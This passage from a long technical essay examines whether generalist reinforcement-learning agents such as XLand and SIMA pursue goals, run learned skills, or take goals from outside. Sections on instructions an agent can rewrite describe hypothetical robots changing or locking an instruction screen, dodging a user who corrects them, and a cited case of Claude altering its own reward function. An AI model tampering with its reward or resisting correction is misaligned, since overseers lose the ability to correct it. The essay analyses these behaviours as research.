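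In the training rooms, the two descriptions predict the same movements, even after some accidents. If the ball slips out of the gripper, a planner picks it up again because the ball is still visible, and the routines pick it up again because a ball on the floor triggers a grasp. Although this recovery looks purposeful, we can't use it to distinguish a planner from a set of routines.

A better test is a room where the ball is already behind a cupboard. The planner would leave it there, while the routines would fetch it, carry it past the camera and drop it in the box. The developers could also replace the wooden box with a glass one. The routines would still put the ball in the box, but the planner would look for another hiding place, provided it has learned that the camera sees through glass. The developers would have to check that separately, perhaps by asking it to fetch things from behind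 a window.

The room that best distinguishes the two robots has a ball and a pile of blocks but no box. A planner can hide the ball by stacking the blocks into a wall in front of it. The other robot has always stacked in response to the word "stack", which nobody has said, so it will probably carry the ball around or stop.

### Can routines add up to goal pursuit?

A defender of general goal pursuit might say that a large enough set of routines with a good enough selector would also build the wall, so the dispute is only about words. Whether that is right depends largely on how the selector works. If it picks the routine that earned reward in the most similar room, nothing would lead it to pick stacking, however many routines it can choose from. If it predicts what each routine would do to the camera's view and picks accordingly, it will build the wall, but then it is a planner that uses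 routines as its actions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently competent agent must have a model of the world, whatever its parts are called. The defender is therefore right about agents that do handle the new cases, but adding skills doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle them.

A second reply is that conflicting routines will develop into consistent preferences. Suppose the robot hides a ball whenever it sees one lying loose, and fetches one whenever it sees an empty mat. It might spend an afternoon carrying the same ball back and forth. XLand gives reward at each step, so such a loop loses reward, and training will tend to remove it if it occurs. But resolving a conflict earns no reward if the conflict never occurs in training. The maze network still tended to head for both the corner and the cheese after 200 million steps, because reaching the corner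 had always brought it near the cheese.

Contributors to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, an online discussion, take this reply further. One of them thinks shard theory describes today's language models fairly well but expects smarter systems to become more coherent, perhaps as maximisers of whichever goals win the competition. That is a prediction about reflection and intelligence, and the mechanism of reward neither supports it nor rules it out. (Whether the choices of actual models become more consistent is an empirical question with its own literature.)

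The strongest objection to this view is that longer and broader training will replace routines with search. Hubinger and colleagues gave one reason with their toy model, in which effort spent on search helps with every task. Turner concedes that with a broad enough curriculum, many tasks together may reinforce thinking about reward, while few tasks reinforce any one task-specific structure. He adds that training selects just as strongly for agents that just do the rewarded activities. But his concession matters more for generalist agents than for almost any others, because a broad curriculum defines them.

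Much also depends on the algorithm and on what the network already knows. Turner's argument mainly covers methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning in a model of the world. The writer Gwern objected that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward (see *when is reward ever the optimization target*). In a later review of the essay, Turner withdraws one of its arguments. He had assumed that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training and so would have no thoughts of reward to strengthen, but language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

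Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer. He would consider himself wrong if a system chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and tried to influence the reward signal itself, all without having been told or shown how. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That figure measures tampering, however, and Turner grants that there were no experimental data on agents that do a task because they expect a grader to approve. This is the kind of reward-seeking that a broad curriculum would be most likely to produce.

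### What to expect if the view is right

Success on a held-out task should depend on how closely its situations resemble those in training, and much less on how many tasks the agent trained on. The robot should manage a new room with a familiar box, and also "fetch the ball, then stack the blocks" if the end of one routine looks like the start of the next. It should do badly when it has to use one skill to achieve the goal of another. Extra time to think should help little, because the agent has nothing to work out.

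When the agent fails, it should often do so by skilfully carrying out a well-practised behaviour in the wrong place. An observer should be able to predict these failures from surface features, without considering what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, the straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the maze network's choices.

Practice at one task should help with another when the two share situations and movements. Practice at fetching blocks should improve stacking, since both begin with a grasp, but practice at captioning photographs should not. If two tasks require different actions in response to the same observation, training on both may make the agent worse at each.

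## The view that the goal comes from outside the agent

People who hold the third view think training has given generalist agents goal-conditioned competence but no intrinsic goals, so a person or a program still has to supply the goal. The first two views differ over how an agent gets from a goal to an outcome, while this one is about whose goal it is.

When the agent observes everything relevant, the current state s can stand in for the history h, and the policy becomes π(a | s, g). If g stays fixed, what remains is an ordinary policy for one goal, so π is a family of policies with one member per goal. In training, a program draws g from the task distribution and a grader applies the matching reward r_g. Training then raises the average total reward over goals,

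E_g [ Σ_t r_g(s_t) ]

and this never requires the agent to choose between goals.

Some training methods even change the goal after the agent has acted. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes hindsight learning, which reuses failed attempts. Suppose a robot is told to put a cup on the windowsill and drops it in the sink. The training program relabels the episode as a successful attempt at "put the cup in the sink" and trains the robot on that. Because the robot acts on one goal and learns from another, there is little reason to expect training to attach it to either.

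The notation isn't evidence for this view over the skills view. Colas and colleagues point out that it also fits a set of entirely separate policies, with g as the index that picks one. An agent shows goal-conditioned competence only if it can handle values of g that it never trained on.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could learn to do almost any task without becoming an agent with goals of its own. General ability would come from a collection of services, each doing a limited job that ends, such as translating a book or designing an engine. He applies the same argument to agents trained on open-ended, human-like tasks. Curiosity, imagination and imitation can teach an agent an unlimited range of bounded tasks, he argues, but learning them doesn't imply having anything like a life goal. He thinks people expect otherwise because in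 animals skills and drives evolved together.

He also denies that agents value reward. When DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games, the games' scores were on such different scales that researchers had to keep adjusting them to get a useful training signal. If the scores had measured how much the agent valued each result, the researchers could have simply added them up. Turner later reached a similar conclusion from the update rule.

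Drexler replies that the argument about shared steps applies only to some goals. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once remarked to him that an agent could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. But Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Gathering resources or protecting its goal for the future would waste effort, which developers can train it to avoid.

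Drexler's expectations about design have held up less well. He saw no compelling advantage in training a single undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, and three years later DeepMind built such a system, Gato. He judged in a retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, that his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged from anything he had anticipated. His claim about goals is compatible with this, since one network can provide many services.

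Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, calls the default "responsive agency", meaning that systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. He allows that reinforcement learning, imitation of human writing, or a design that keeps goals active can produce goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour. He says he needs to show only that some ways of building capable systems keep them steerable. This is easier to defend than a claim about all capable systems, but it helps less with XLand or SIMA, where the question is what particular training runs produced.

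The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a more popular version of this view in *What Does AI Want?*, where he writes that AI systems will "just sit there" if nobody asks them anything. This is true of a chatbot waiting for a message, but it describes the program that runs the network more than the network itself. An XLand agent has to choose an action at every step, whatever goal formula it is given.

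### Folding the goal into the state

There is an obvious reply to all this, which is that an agent that does whatever its input says has one goal after all, namely to do what its input says. The reply is mathematically correct. Treat the instruction as part of the situation, and define

s′ = (s, g)  and  r′(s′) = r_g(s).

The world moves as before, and the instruction stays where it is:

P′((s_{t+1}, g) | (s_t, g), a) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a).

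Transitions that change g have probability zero. The agent now has an ordinary policy π(a | s′) and a single reward function r′. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) uses this construction so that any reinforcement learning algorithm built for one goal can handle many. This works because a policy that is optimal for the folded problem is also optimal for the original one.

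Suppose a cup can be in the sink or on the windowsill, and the instruction can name either place. The folded problem has four states, and r′ is 1 in the two where the cup's location matches the instruction. A robot that seemed to have two goals now has one permanent goal, to make the cup's location match the instruction, but it makes the same movements and collects the same reward as before.

Conversely, a robot with an intrinsic goal of bare tables can be written as π(a | s, g) with g fixed at "clear the tables". Legg and Hutter noticed the same ambiguity in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They describe a reward-maximising agent's goal as fixed "in a sense", because the agent always maximises reward, but flexible from a broader perspective, because the environment determines what earns reward.

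So the existence of r′ is not evidence that training put a goal inside the agent. Drexler makes a related point about utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. Even a system that never does anything maximises some utility function, such as one that values all outcomes equally.

The folded goal is also peculiar because a perfectly trained robot's behavior could not reveal whether it prefers a success at the windowsill to a success at the sink. A person who wanted both could usually say which mattered more. No action changes g, so the folded world consists of separate copies of the house, one per instruction, and the robot cannot move between them. Multiplying all the rewards in the windowsill copy by ten would therefore leave the best action in every state the same.

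### An instruction the agent can rewrite

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that the basic formalism assumes an unchanging reward function, and that this assumption can fail when the reward comes from a physical system that is part of the world.

Suppose the robot's instruction is on a touchscreen, and the grader reads the same screen. The robot has ten steps and earns 1 for each step on which the displayed instruction is satisfied. The cup is on the table, and the instruction is to put it on the windowsill, six steps away. The robot can carry the cup there and earn 4 in the remaining steps, or it can use one step to change the instruction to "leave the cup on the table" and earn 9.

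An agent whose goal really is r′, "satisfy whatever the input says", should change the screen, so a goal that sounds like obedience gives the agent a reason to tamper. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a formal test for this. The test caps the value of having a changed goal at the value of keeping the present one. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal gave the agent a reason to tamper. With the cap, carrying the cup is the robot's best choice again.

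Suppose the robot judges outcomes by its current instruction and expects its owner to change "windowsill" to "sink" at step three. If it foresees that it will follow the new instruction, it has a reason to lock the screen first. Locking takes a step, but the cup then spends three steps on the windowsill instead of none. If the robot instead plans as though its current instruction will stay in force, it leaves the screen alone and changes course when the instruction changes, as the outside-goal view predicts. A robot that ignores the screen altogether is following either its habits or a goal of its own, and a test like the laundry basket is needed to tell which.

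Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version of this problem in a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function initially pays for rocks. Two tiles hold the reward per rock and per diamond, and stepping on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. Walking past the user sets both to their intended values. The optimal behaviour depends on how the agent scores its plans:

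- An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that scores the future by its current reward function, and anticipates that a change would redirect it, avoids both the user and the tiles and gathers rocks.
- An agent that scores the future by its current reward function but ignores the effect of later changes on its own behaviour neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It ends up gathering diamonds.

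These are calculations about optimal agents, and Everitt and colleagues did not train networks to see which kind of agent they would get. They also stress that one cannot identify tampering from an ordinary formal description of the grid without first deciding that the tiles are a reward function rather than ordinary floor.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Everitt's earlier result that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. The agent that gathers rocks meets this condition and leaves its reward function alone, but it also dodges the person trying to correct it, so "harmless" here does not mean that the agent accepts correction.

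A test of whether an agent will let its goal be changed has to use a change that would affect what the agent does. In the toy worlds of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that builds petrol or electric cars resists changes to its reward function only if they would alter what it builds. It is indifferent to an increase in the reward for electric cars if petrol cars would still earn more. Similarly, we learn very little if a robot lets its owner replace "sink" with "kitchen sink" in a house with one sink, because the robot would go to the same sink either way.

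### What training in XLand left open

A player in XLand observes its goal formula, but the formula is not an object in the world. As Stooke and colleagues define it, the state contains things like the positions and velocities of objects and players, and an agent's actions can affect only those. The goal stays the same throughout an episode. Training therefore couldn't favour an agent that scores plans by its original goal over one that scores them by the goal currently in its input, because both would get identical rewards in every episode. It also couldn't strengthen guarding or rewriting a goal, because no episode contained either act.

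The absence of goal-guarding in XLand is therefore not evidence about whether these agents would guard their goals if they could. It neither counts against the view that agents will have intrinsic goals nor supports the view that their goals come from outside. The same applies to Zhu's much more recent formulation of the generalist-agent problem, from October 2026, in which the task also comes from outside and stays fixed within an episode.

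XLand did reward behavior close to protecting a goal. Some players carry a gadget that removes another player for three seconds, or about 22 of an episode's 900 steps, and then returns it to its starting place. An agent that has to hold a sphere to earn reward does better if it avoids being removed, so training could teach it to protect its ability to act. But the agent returns with the same goal formula, so avoiding removal protects its time and position rather than its goal.

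Drexler's argument about bounded tasks doesn't fill this gap. The touchscreen episode lasts only ten steps, yet one of the robots still has a reason to lock the screen. Guarding a goal can help an agent whenever it expects the goal to be changed before the task ends and can prevent the change, and both conditions can hold in a two-minute task. Bounded tasks do remove the reason to guard a goal after the task is over, which matters more for large-scale risk.

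Nate Soares, who worries about AI takeover, uses a behavioural standard for wanting in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, under which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Like the laundry-basket test, this standard distinguishes goal pursuit from habit, but it doesn't distinguish an instructed goal from an intrinsic one, which requires changing the instruction.

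Agents built on language models can face such changes of goal, because their instructions can be revised or can specify a switch. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents with a prompt to minimise emissions until a threshold had passed and then maximise profit. Most of the models drifted from the active goal in both phases. This looks more like unreliable instruction-following than like agents guarding a goal against change, since drift in the first phase is a failure to keep the goal the agent already had.

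### Agents that choose their own goals

Some researchers build agents that nobody has to instruct. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", if it generates its own goals and learning signals. At the start of an episode, a sampling module picks a goal based on the situation. The policy then acts on that goal, and the agent scores the result with its own reward function and updates itself. Boudry's remark about systems that just sit there is not true of these agents.

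In this literature, a goal is a pair (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact code for the goal and R_g measures progress towards it. Colas and colleagues start from a definition in psychology, in which a goal represents a future object that an organism "is committed to approach or avoid". The pair includes the representation and adds a measure of progress, but it has no separate term for the commitment that an intrinsic goal would need.

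In practice, the chosen goals tend not to last. One rule in the survey ranks goals by

(1 − success rate) × learning progress,

where learning progress is the size of the recent change in the agent's competence. Say the robot succeeds at fetching 90% of the time, with progress of 0.05, and at stacking 30% of the time, with progress of 0.2. Fetching scores 0.005 and stacking 0.14, so it practises stacking. When stacking reaches 95% and progress falls to 0.01, its score drops to 0.0005 and the robot goes back to fetching or on to something new. It was never attached to stacked blocks.

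Whether an agent counts as autotelic can also depend on where we draw its boundary. DeepMind's Agent57 plays Atari games, and at the start of each episode a mechanism chooses how to mix the game's score with a bonus for exploration. Its makers don't mention goals, but Colas and colleagues observe that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the mechanism as part of the agent. We could do the same with XLand's task generator, or with the second Gemini model that sets tasks for SIMA 2. This is the folding argument again, and redrawing the boundary doesn't change how any of these systems behave.

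A module that generates goals doesn't make those goals intrinsic, because the policy still receives each one as an input and drops it when the next arrives. A better candidate for an intrinsic goal is whatever guides the module's choice, such as a preference for goals on which the agent is improving. When engineers write that preference by hand, it is theirs, and the policy is rewarded only for reaching the current goal. The case is less clear when the module is itself trained by reinforcement learning, as in some systems that reward it for proposing goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. The module could learn to favour particular outcomes that happened to go with suitable difficulty, and the whole system would then keep returning to them without anyone's instruction.

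Colas and colleagues hope eventually to give trained autotelic agents goals that the researchers choose. They could also use this to test where an agent's goals come from, by asking a robot to spend an hour fetching, a task it mastered long ago and can learn nothing more from. If it fetches for the full hour, its competence is available to whoever supplies the goal. If it keeps leaving to stack blocks while the goal-sampling module is switched off, a preference among goals has become part of the policy.

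## Do agents succeed at goals and worlds they never trained on?

Agents that have learned to pursue goals in general should do better on new tasks as their training becomes more varied, while agents that have learned a collection of skills should succeed only where a new task resembles an old one. In the 2021 XLand study, an early and very large test, Stooke and colleagues tried their agents on games and worlds kept out of training.

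### Goals written as formulas

The relations in XLand's goal formulas have exact definitions. *Near* means at most one metre apart, *on* means touching the top of a floor, and *hold* means gripping an object with a beam. *See* means that something is in a player's field of view or, for two objects, that nothing blocks the line between them. These relations, applied to nine kinds of object, two players and five floor colours, produce 212 predicates, which are basic statements that are either true or false at any moment.

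"And" joins predicates into an option, and "or" joins options into a goal. Let φ_ij(s) be 1 if predicate j of option i is true in world state s, and 0 if it is false. The reward for goal g is

r_g(s) = max_i [ min_j φ_ij(s) ]

The minimum is 1 only when every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is complete. Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". The player is holding the purple sphere, but the yellow one is three metres away and the opponent is behind a wall. The first option gives min(1, 0) = 0 and the second gives 0, so the reward is max(0, 0) = 0 even though one predicate is true. When the player carries the purple sphere over to the yellow one, the first option gives min(1, 1) = 1, and the reward is max(1, 0) = 1 for each step that both predicates stay true.

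Well-known games can be written as short formulas in this language. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)). In a simple version of capture the flag, each player's goal is to have the black cube on its own floor and off the other player's. With 200 predicates, the language can express more than 10^18 different goals with three options of three predicates each.

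### How the agents trained

Reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of XLand tasks failed, so Stooke and colleagues filtered the tasks with a method called dynamic task generation. For each proposed task, the training program ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent seldom scored high but usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly.

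The best thresholds for "high" and "badly" change as an agent improves, so population-based training adjusts them automatically. Several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds, and the program regularly compares their scores on a separate set of validation tasks. When one agent clearly dominates another, the program replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly alters some of the copy's settings.

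Stooke and colleagues trained five such populations in sequence. For the first 4 billion steps of each new generation, they also trained the agents to match the action probabilities of the previous generation's best agent, a technique called distillation. That earlier agent then joined the pool of other players.

The first two generations of agents trained with self reward-play, which replaces the usual reward r_t with |r_t − r_{t−1}|. This rewards an agent whenever its goal becomes true or stops being true, so an agent told to hold a sphere gets 1 for picking it up and 1 for dropping it. The usual reward discourages exploration because an agent can't see its reward, and once it happens to satisfy its goal, moving anything risks losing reward. Self reward-play taught agents to change things but not to keep them as the goal required, so generations three to five went back to the usual reward.

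Unusually, the network's memory processes what the agent sees and feels without receiving the goal. A goal-attention module then uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of the memory. If the goal contains several options, such as "A or B", the module repeats this step for each option separately, estimates how much reward each would bring, and shifts the agent towards an option with a higher estimated reward than the goal as a whole. The design reflects a simple theorem that the best achievable score for "A or B" is never lower than the best score for A.

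### The scores

According to DeepMind, each final agent had played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, over 200 billion steps. The test set had 11,746 tasks, made from 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, each with seven different co-players. The best agent earned some reward on 95% of them. Stooke and colleagues found that a human couldn't have done the rest either. Most required making an unwilling opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor, and in one a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

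"Some reward" means reward on at least one step out of 900, which is a low bar. The normalised scores are more informative. They divide the agent's score on each game by the best score a mixture of reference agents could achieve. The final agent's 10th-percentile score was 82%, so it scored at least that on nine games out of ten, and its median was 112%. The second generation earned some reward on 91% of tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was only 23%.

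These scores are relative to other agents. Some of the reference agents had trained on simpler versions of XLand, or only on goals with a single predicate, so a median of 112% doesn't show that the agent played close to perfectly. There is an absolute measure for 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand. The agent averaged 585 points on these, and since no player can get more than 900, that is at least 65% of a perfect score. (One of the 42 tasks rewards the agent for staying where it starts.)

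Stooke and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. Without population-based training, the 10th-percentile score fell by about 20%, and replacing the goal-attention network as well lowered it by about another 30%. Removing only dynamic task generation lowered it by about 65%. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, agents trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of tasks, while agents with neither task filtering nor self reward-play learned nothing useful. The unfiltered tasks were just as varied, so variety alone was not enough for agents to learn.

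### New games, familiar relations

The training program rejected any game that matched a test game, including games that matched only after their colours were swapped. It did not reject games that almost matched, so a test game could differ from a training game in a single relation. The agents had never trained on hide and seek, but they had often trained with the goal of seeing an opponent who was trying to do something else. Capture the flag was also new, but it combined relations that the agents already knew. The controls and physics were the same in training and testing.

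The agents can't have got these results by memorising solutions to whole games, but they may have learned a skill for each relation and a way to combine them, which would also work for a great many formulas.

The hand-made tasks differed more from training, and the agent never scored on six of them. In one, it had to build a bridge across a chasm, but it fell in and stayed there. The generated worlds never contained a place that a player couldn't leave. The agent may have repeated a practised approach where it didn't work, as the skills view holds, or it may have planned on the learned assumption that it could always climb out.

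The agent also failed a task in which another player followed it around and it had to lead that player to a particular floor. It never tested how the other player would react. It learned to lead the other player after about 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task. Across selected hand-made tasks, the same amount of extra training raised the agent's average score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point limit. New networks given only that extra training reached about 9% and scored nothing on most tasks. The earlier training was therefore useful well beyond the tasks it covered, although the agent often needed practice to use it.

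### Switching, climbing and shuffling

In one episode, the agent could meet its goal by putting a black pyramid either on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first it could see only the floor and headed for it. When a yellow sphere came into view, the agent's estimate for that option rose sharply, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead. The designers had built much of this apparent change of plan into the network by making it compare options.

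In another episode, a purple pyramid was on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab with a gadget and climbed up. The throw may have been luck, though freezing the slab suggests that the agent registered that it was useful. But the agent never scored on six hand-made tasks, one of which also required using objects to climb to a target, so the ability was unreliable at best.

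The third episode is the most informative. The agent had to get a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple cube but not near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it found the row by chance, looked again and stopped.

The agent's ability to recognise a goal seems to have been more general than its ways of reaching one. It received no reward signal that could have shown it when to stop, so it had to compare the scene with a formula, which could have been any of an enormous number. But shuffling the objects when nothing else works could be just one more skill in a collection. A planner would have predicted that a row satisfies the formula and then built one, whereas this agent needed only to recognise success when it saw it. DeepMind was cautious about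 such episodes, writing that it was "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" and that the behaviours often looked accidental, although they occurred consistently.

The network's internal states fit this reading. Stooke and colleagues recorded 180,000 of them and arranged them on a map of 900 points so that similar states lay close together. They counted a property as represented if a state's place on the map was enough to guess the property with at least 80% accuracy, weighting true and false cases equally. By this test, the network represented whether the agent was holding something, whether it was early in the episode, and whether the goal was currently satisfied. It did not represent the truth of every relation in the goal, which suggests that the agent kept track mainly of the option it was pursuing.

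However, training had explicitly taught the network to predict which of the goal's predicates were true, so its ability to detect when they were true is unsurprising. The analysis also didn't test for predictions of a particular action's results, which a planner would need.

### Whose goal was it?

Two further experiments give evidence on whether the agent took its goal from the formula. In the first, Stooke and colleagues lengthened the episodes of 500 simple tasks and changed the goal a third of the way through, which the agent had never experienced in training. It did almost as well on the new goal as an agent whose memory they had wiped at the switch. This result fits goal-conditioned competence, since an agent attached to its first goal should have done worse. But the network's memory never received the goal, so it had little opportunity to retain the old one. Stooke and colleagues think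 this design may explain the result. The agent also had no way to prevent the switch.

In the second experiment, the agent could put either of two equally distant spheres on an orange floor, while another player wanted one of them for a grey floor. When copies of the same agent played each other, agents with more training chose the uncontested sphere more often, although this did not generally increase their score. Either sphere satisfied the formula, so the formula can't explain this tendency. It could be a habit formed by losing objects to strong opponents, or a weak preference for avoiding conflict. The agents did best, relative to the reference agents, in the most competitive games, so they seem to have set this tendency aside when the formula required them to compete.

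### How many worlds are enough?

None of the ablations varied the number of training tasks, but researchers had already done this for simpler games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of generated games, and reports results for agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. Agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that about 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a simple grid world whose levels vary less. XLand's 4,000 worlds fall between these figures, but its agents also had to cope with new goals.

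Both views can explain such a curve. A general procedure may become worth learning once there are too many levels for separate habits. Or more levels may make it more likely that the agent has already seen something similar, which is the explanation the 2023 paper offers. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and Rodriguez Torrado, 2018) gives some support to the second explanation. Agents trained on generated levels could play new levels from the same generator in some games, but their success on levels designed by people depended heavily on how the generator worked.

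Success on new tasks also reveals little about how an agent succeeds. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares Skipper, an agent designed to plan, with one without built-in planning. Both generalised better with more training tasks. The agent without built-in planning could match Skipper only when every training episode was a new task. Enough variety can therefore make up for the lack of built-in planning, but the scores can't show whether the network learned to plan anyway or no longer needed to.

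Open versions of XLand have greatly reduced the compute these experiments need. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) combines XLand-style rules and goals with a grid world that runs at millions of steps per second, and includes millions of ready-made tasks. *XLand-100B* (2024), which presents a dataset built from it, says that most earlier research used simple or small task distributions because training on many tasks took so much compute. *Kinetix* (2024) provides a generator of physics puzzles and 74 hand-designed levels, so researchers can test whether agents also succeed on puzzles unlike those the generator tends to produce.

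*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within fixed rules from adding environments with different rules, and argues that the first improves generalisation only within those rules. XLand mostly added tasks, since its layouts and goals changed but its physics and controls didn't. *EnvFactory* (2026) tested the second approach on language models learning to use software tools. Their scores on unseen tasks rose as the number of training environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85. The paper describes diminishing returns, but the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, which may explain the smaller gain.

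The most relevant new result comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with a robot policy that could already do many tasks unreliably, and let it practise on a growing number of them. One method trained the policy to imitate its own successes. Another left the policy unchanged and trained a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given task. The critic scored several possible actions, and the robot took the one with the highest estimate. A third method trained the policy itself to choose actions that the critic scored highly.

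Practising more tasks improved performance on tasks outside the training set, including tasks with new types of object. Both methods that used a critic generalised considerably better than imitation, and the third method did best. So estimates of how actions would turn out carried over best, and relying on them is closer to pursuing goals than copying successful movements is. Korniak and colleagues also found that the training tasks had to require many different solution strategies. This fits the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which the pressure towards search depends on how many different policies the tasks need. It is also consistent with the skills view, because an agent that practises more strategies acquires more skills. Korniak and colleagues expected improvement only on test tasks related to the training tasks.

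Small changes to a scene can still make trained agents fail. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) show a navigation agent that finds the fridge in one apartment but fails from the same starting point when the furniture is rearranged. They argue that generating scenes at random wastes training on ones that are too easy, which the XLand results also suggest. They have built a generator that adapts scenes to an agent's weaknesses, but have not yet trained an agent with it.

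### A test that could separate the views

A better experiment would withhold a whole family of goals, not just individual formulas. In XLand, the family could be every goal of hiding an object from the opponent, such as not(see(opponent, black cube)). The agent would still train on goals where the opponent has to see the cube, on other goals with "not", and on moving objects. Researchers would have to remove self reward-play, because it also rewards agents for undoing a goal. They would train several agents on different numbers of games, from a thousand to ten million, and make sure the larger sets contained nothing closer to hiding an object than the smaller sets did.

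The test would take place in an open room with a few slabs. If varied training produces general goal pursuit, agents trained on more games should be better at building a screen to hide the cube. If it produces a collection of skills, the extra games should make little difference, because they are no more similar to this task than the games the other agents played. The researchers should also count attempts. An agent that predicts what the slabs will block should need one or two, while one that shuffles objects until the cube is out of sight should need many.

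To find out whether the agent has goals of its own, the researchers would need to give it a formula that conflicts with something it already favours. They could use the two spheres, with a formula that rewards only the contested one. An agent with goal-conditioned competence should go straight for that sphere. An agent that had come to value avoiding conflict should hesitate, or take the other sphere and earn nothing, even when it is strong enough to win.

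## Do agents that learn within an episode seek whatever earns reward?

The XLand agents of 2021 did not receive their reward as an input, and they often needed further training before they could do an unfamiliar task. In 2016, two groups had shown how an agent could learn a new task with its weights fixed. They trained a network with memory on many tasks and gave it its own rewards as input. Such an agent changes its behaviour according to what has just earned reward, so it might have learned to pursue reward itself.

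### A learning procedure in the memory

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used nearly the same design. At each step, the network receives its latest observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. In RL², as later in AdA, the agent keeps its memory over several trials at the same task. (Duan and colleagues call one attempt an episode and the whole series a trial. AdA's makers swapped the two words.)

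Training adjusts the weights to maximise

E_m [ Σ_k Σ_t r_{k,t} ]

where m is a task drawn from the task distribution and r_{k,t} is the reward at step t of trial k. Because the sum covers every trial, a poor first trial can be worthwhile if it reveals something that improves the later ones. In one experiment, the RL² agent had two trials to reach a target in a small maze, with a penalty for each step. Its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first trial and 39 in the second. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched the maze again.

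During training, reward scales the changes to the network's weights, as in Turner's account of reinforcement learning. In these agents, the network also observes reward, so training can strengthen computations that use it, such as "repeat whatever earned reward last time". Turner's point that reward merely reinforces what the network was already computing therefore doesn't rule out an agent that follows reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, their agents did no better than chance.

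### Two arms, one of them good

A bandit is a slot machine with several arms that pay at different rates. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Its first pull has an expected reward of 0.5. If it pulls the left arm and wins, Bayes' rule gives

P(left is good | win) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and pulling left again has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A loss would have been just as useful, because the agent could switch arms and expect 0.82 from the right one.

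Each further win on the left, or loss on the right, multiplies the odds that left is good by nine. The opposite results divide them by nine. The best policy therefore needs only a counter that adds one for evidence favouring left and subtracts one for evidence favouring right. The agent pulls left when the counter is positive and right when it is negative.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on this bandit and on harder ones with payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.6 and 0.4. (*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later reused all three.) Agents trained on the two easier versions did about as well on the hardest version as agents trained on it. The same counter is the best policy for all three bandits, so this transfer doesn't require broad generalisation.

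The agents did worse when the two arms' payoffs were independent, and the counter explains why. Suppose the left arm gives a reward 60% of the time and the right arm 90%, and the agent starts with a win on the left. It keeps pulling left while the counter is positive. Because the left arm wins more often than it loses, there is a one-in-three chance that the counter never returns to zero and the agent never tries the better arm. The agent's rule maximises reward only if one arm's success implies the other's failure.

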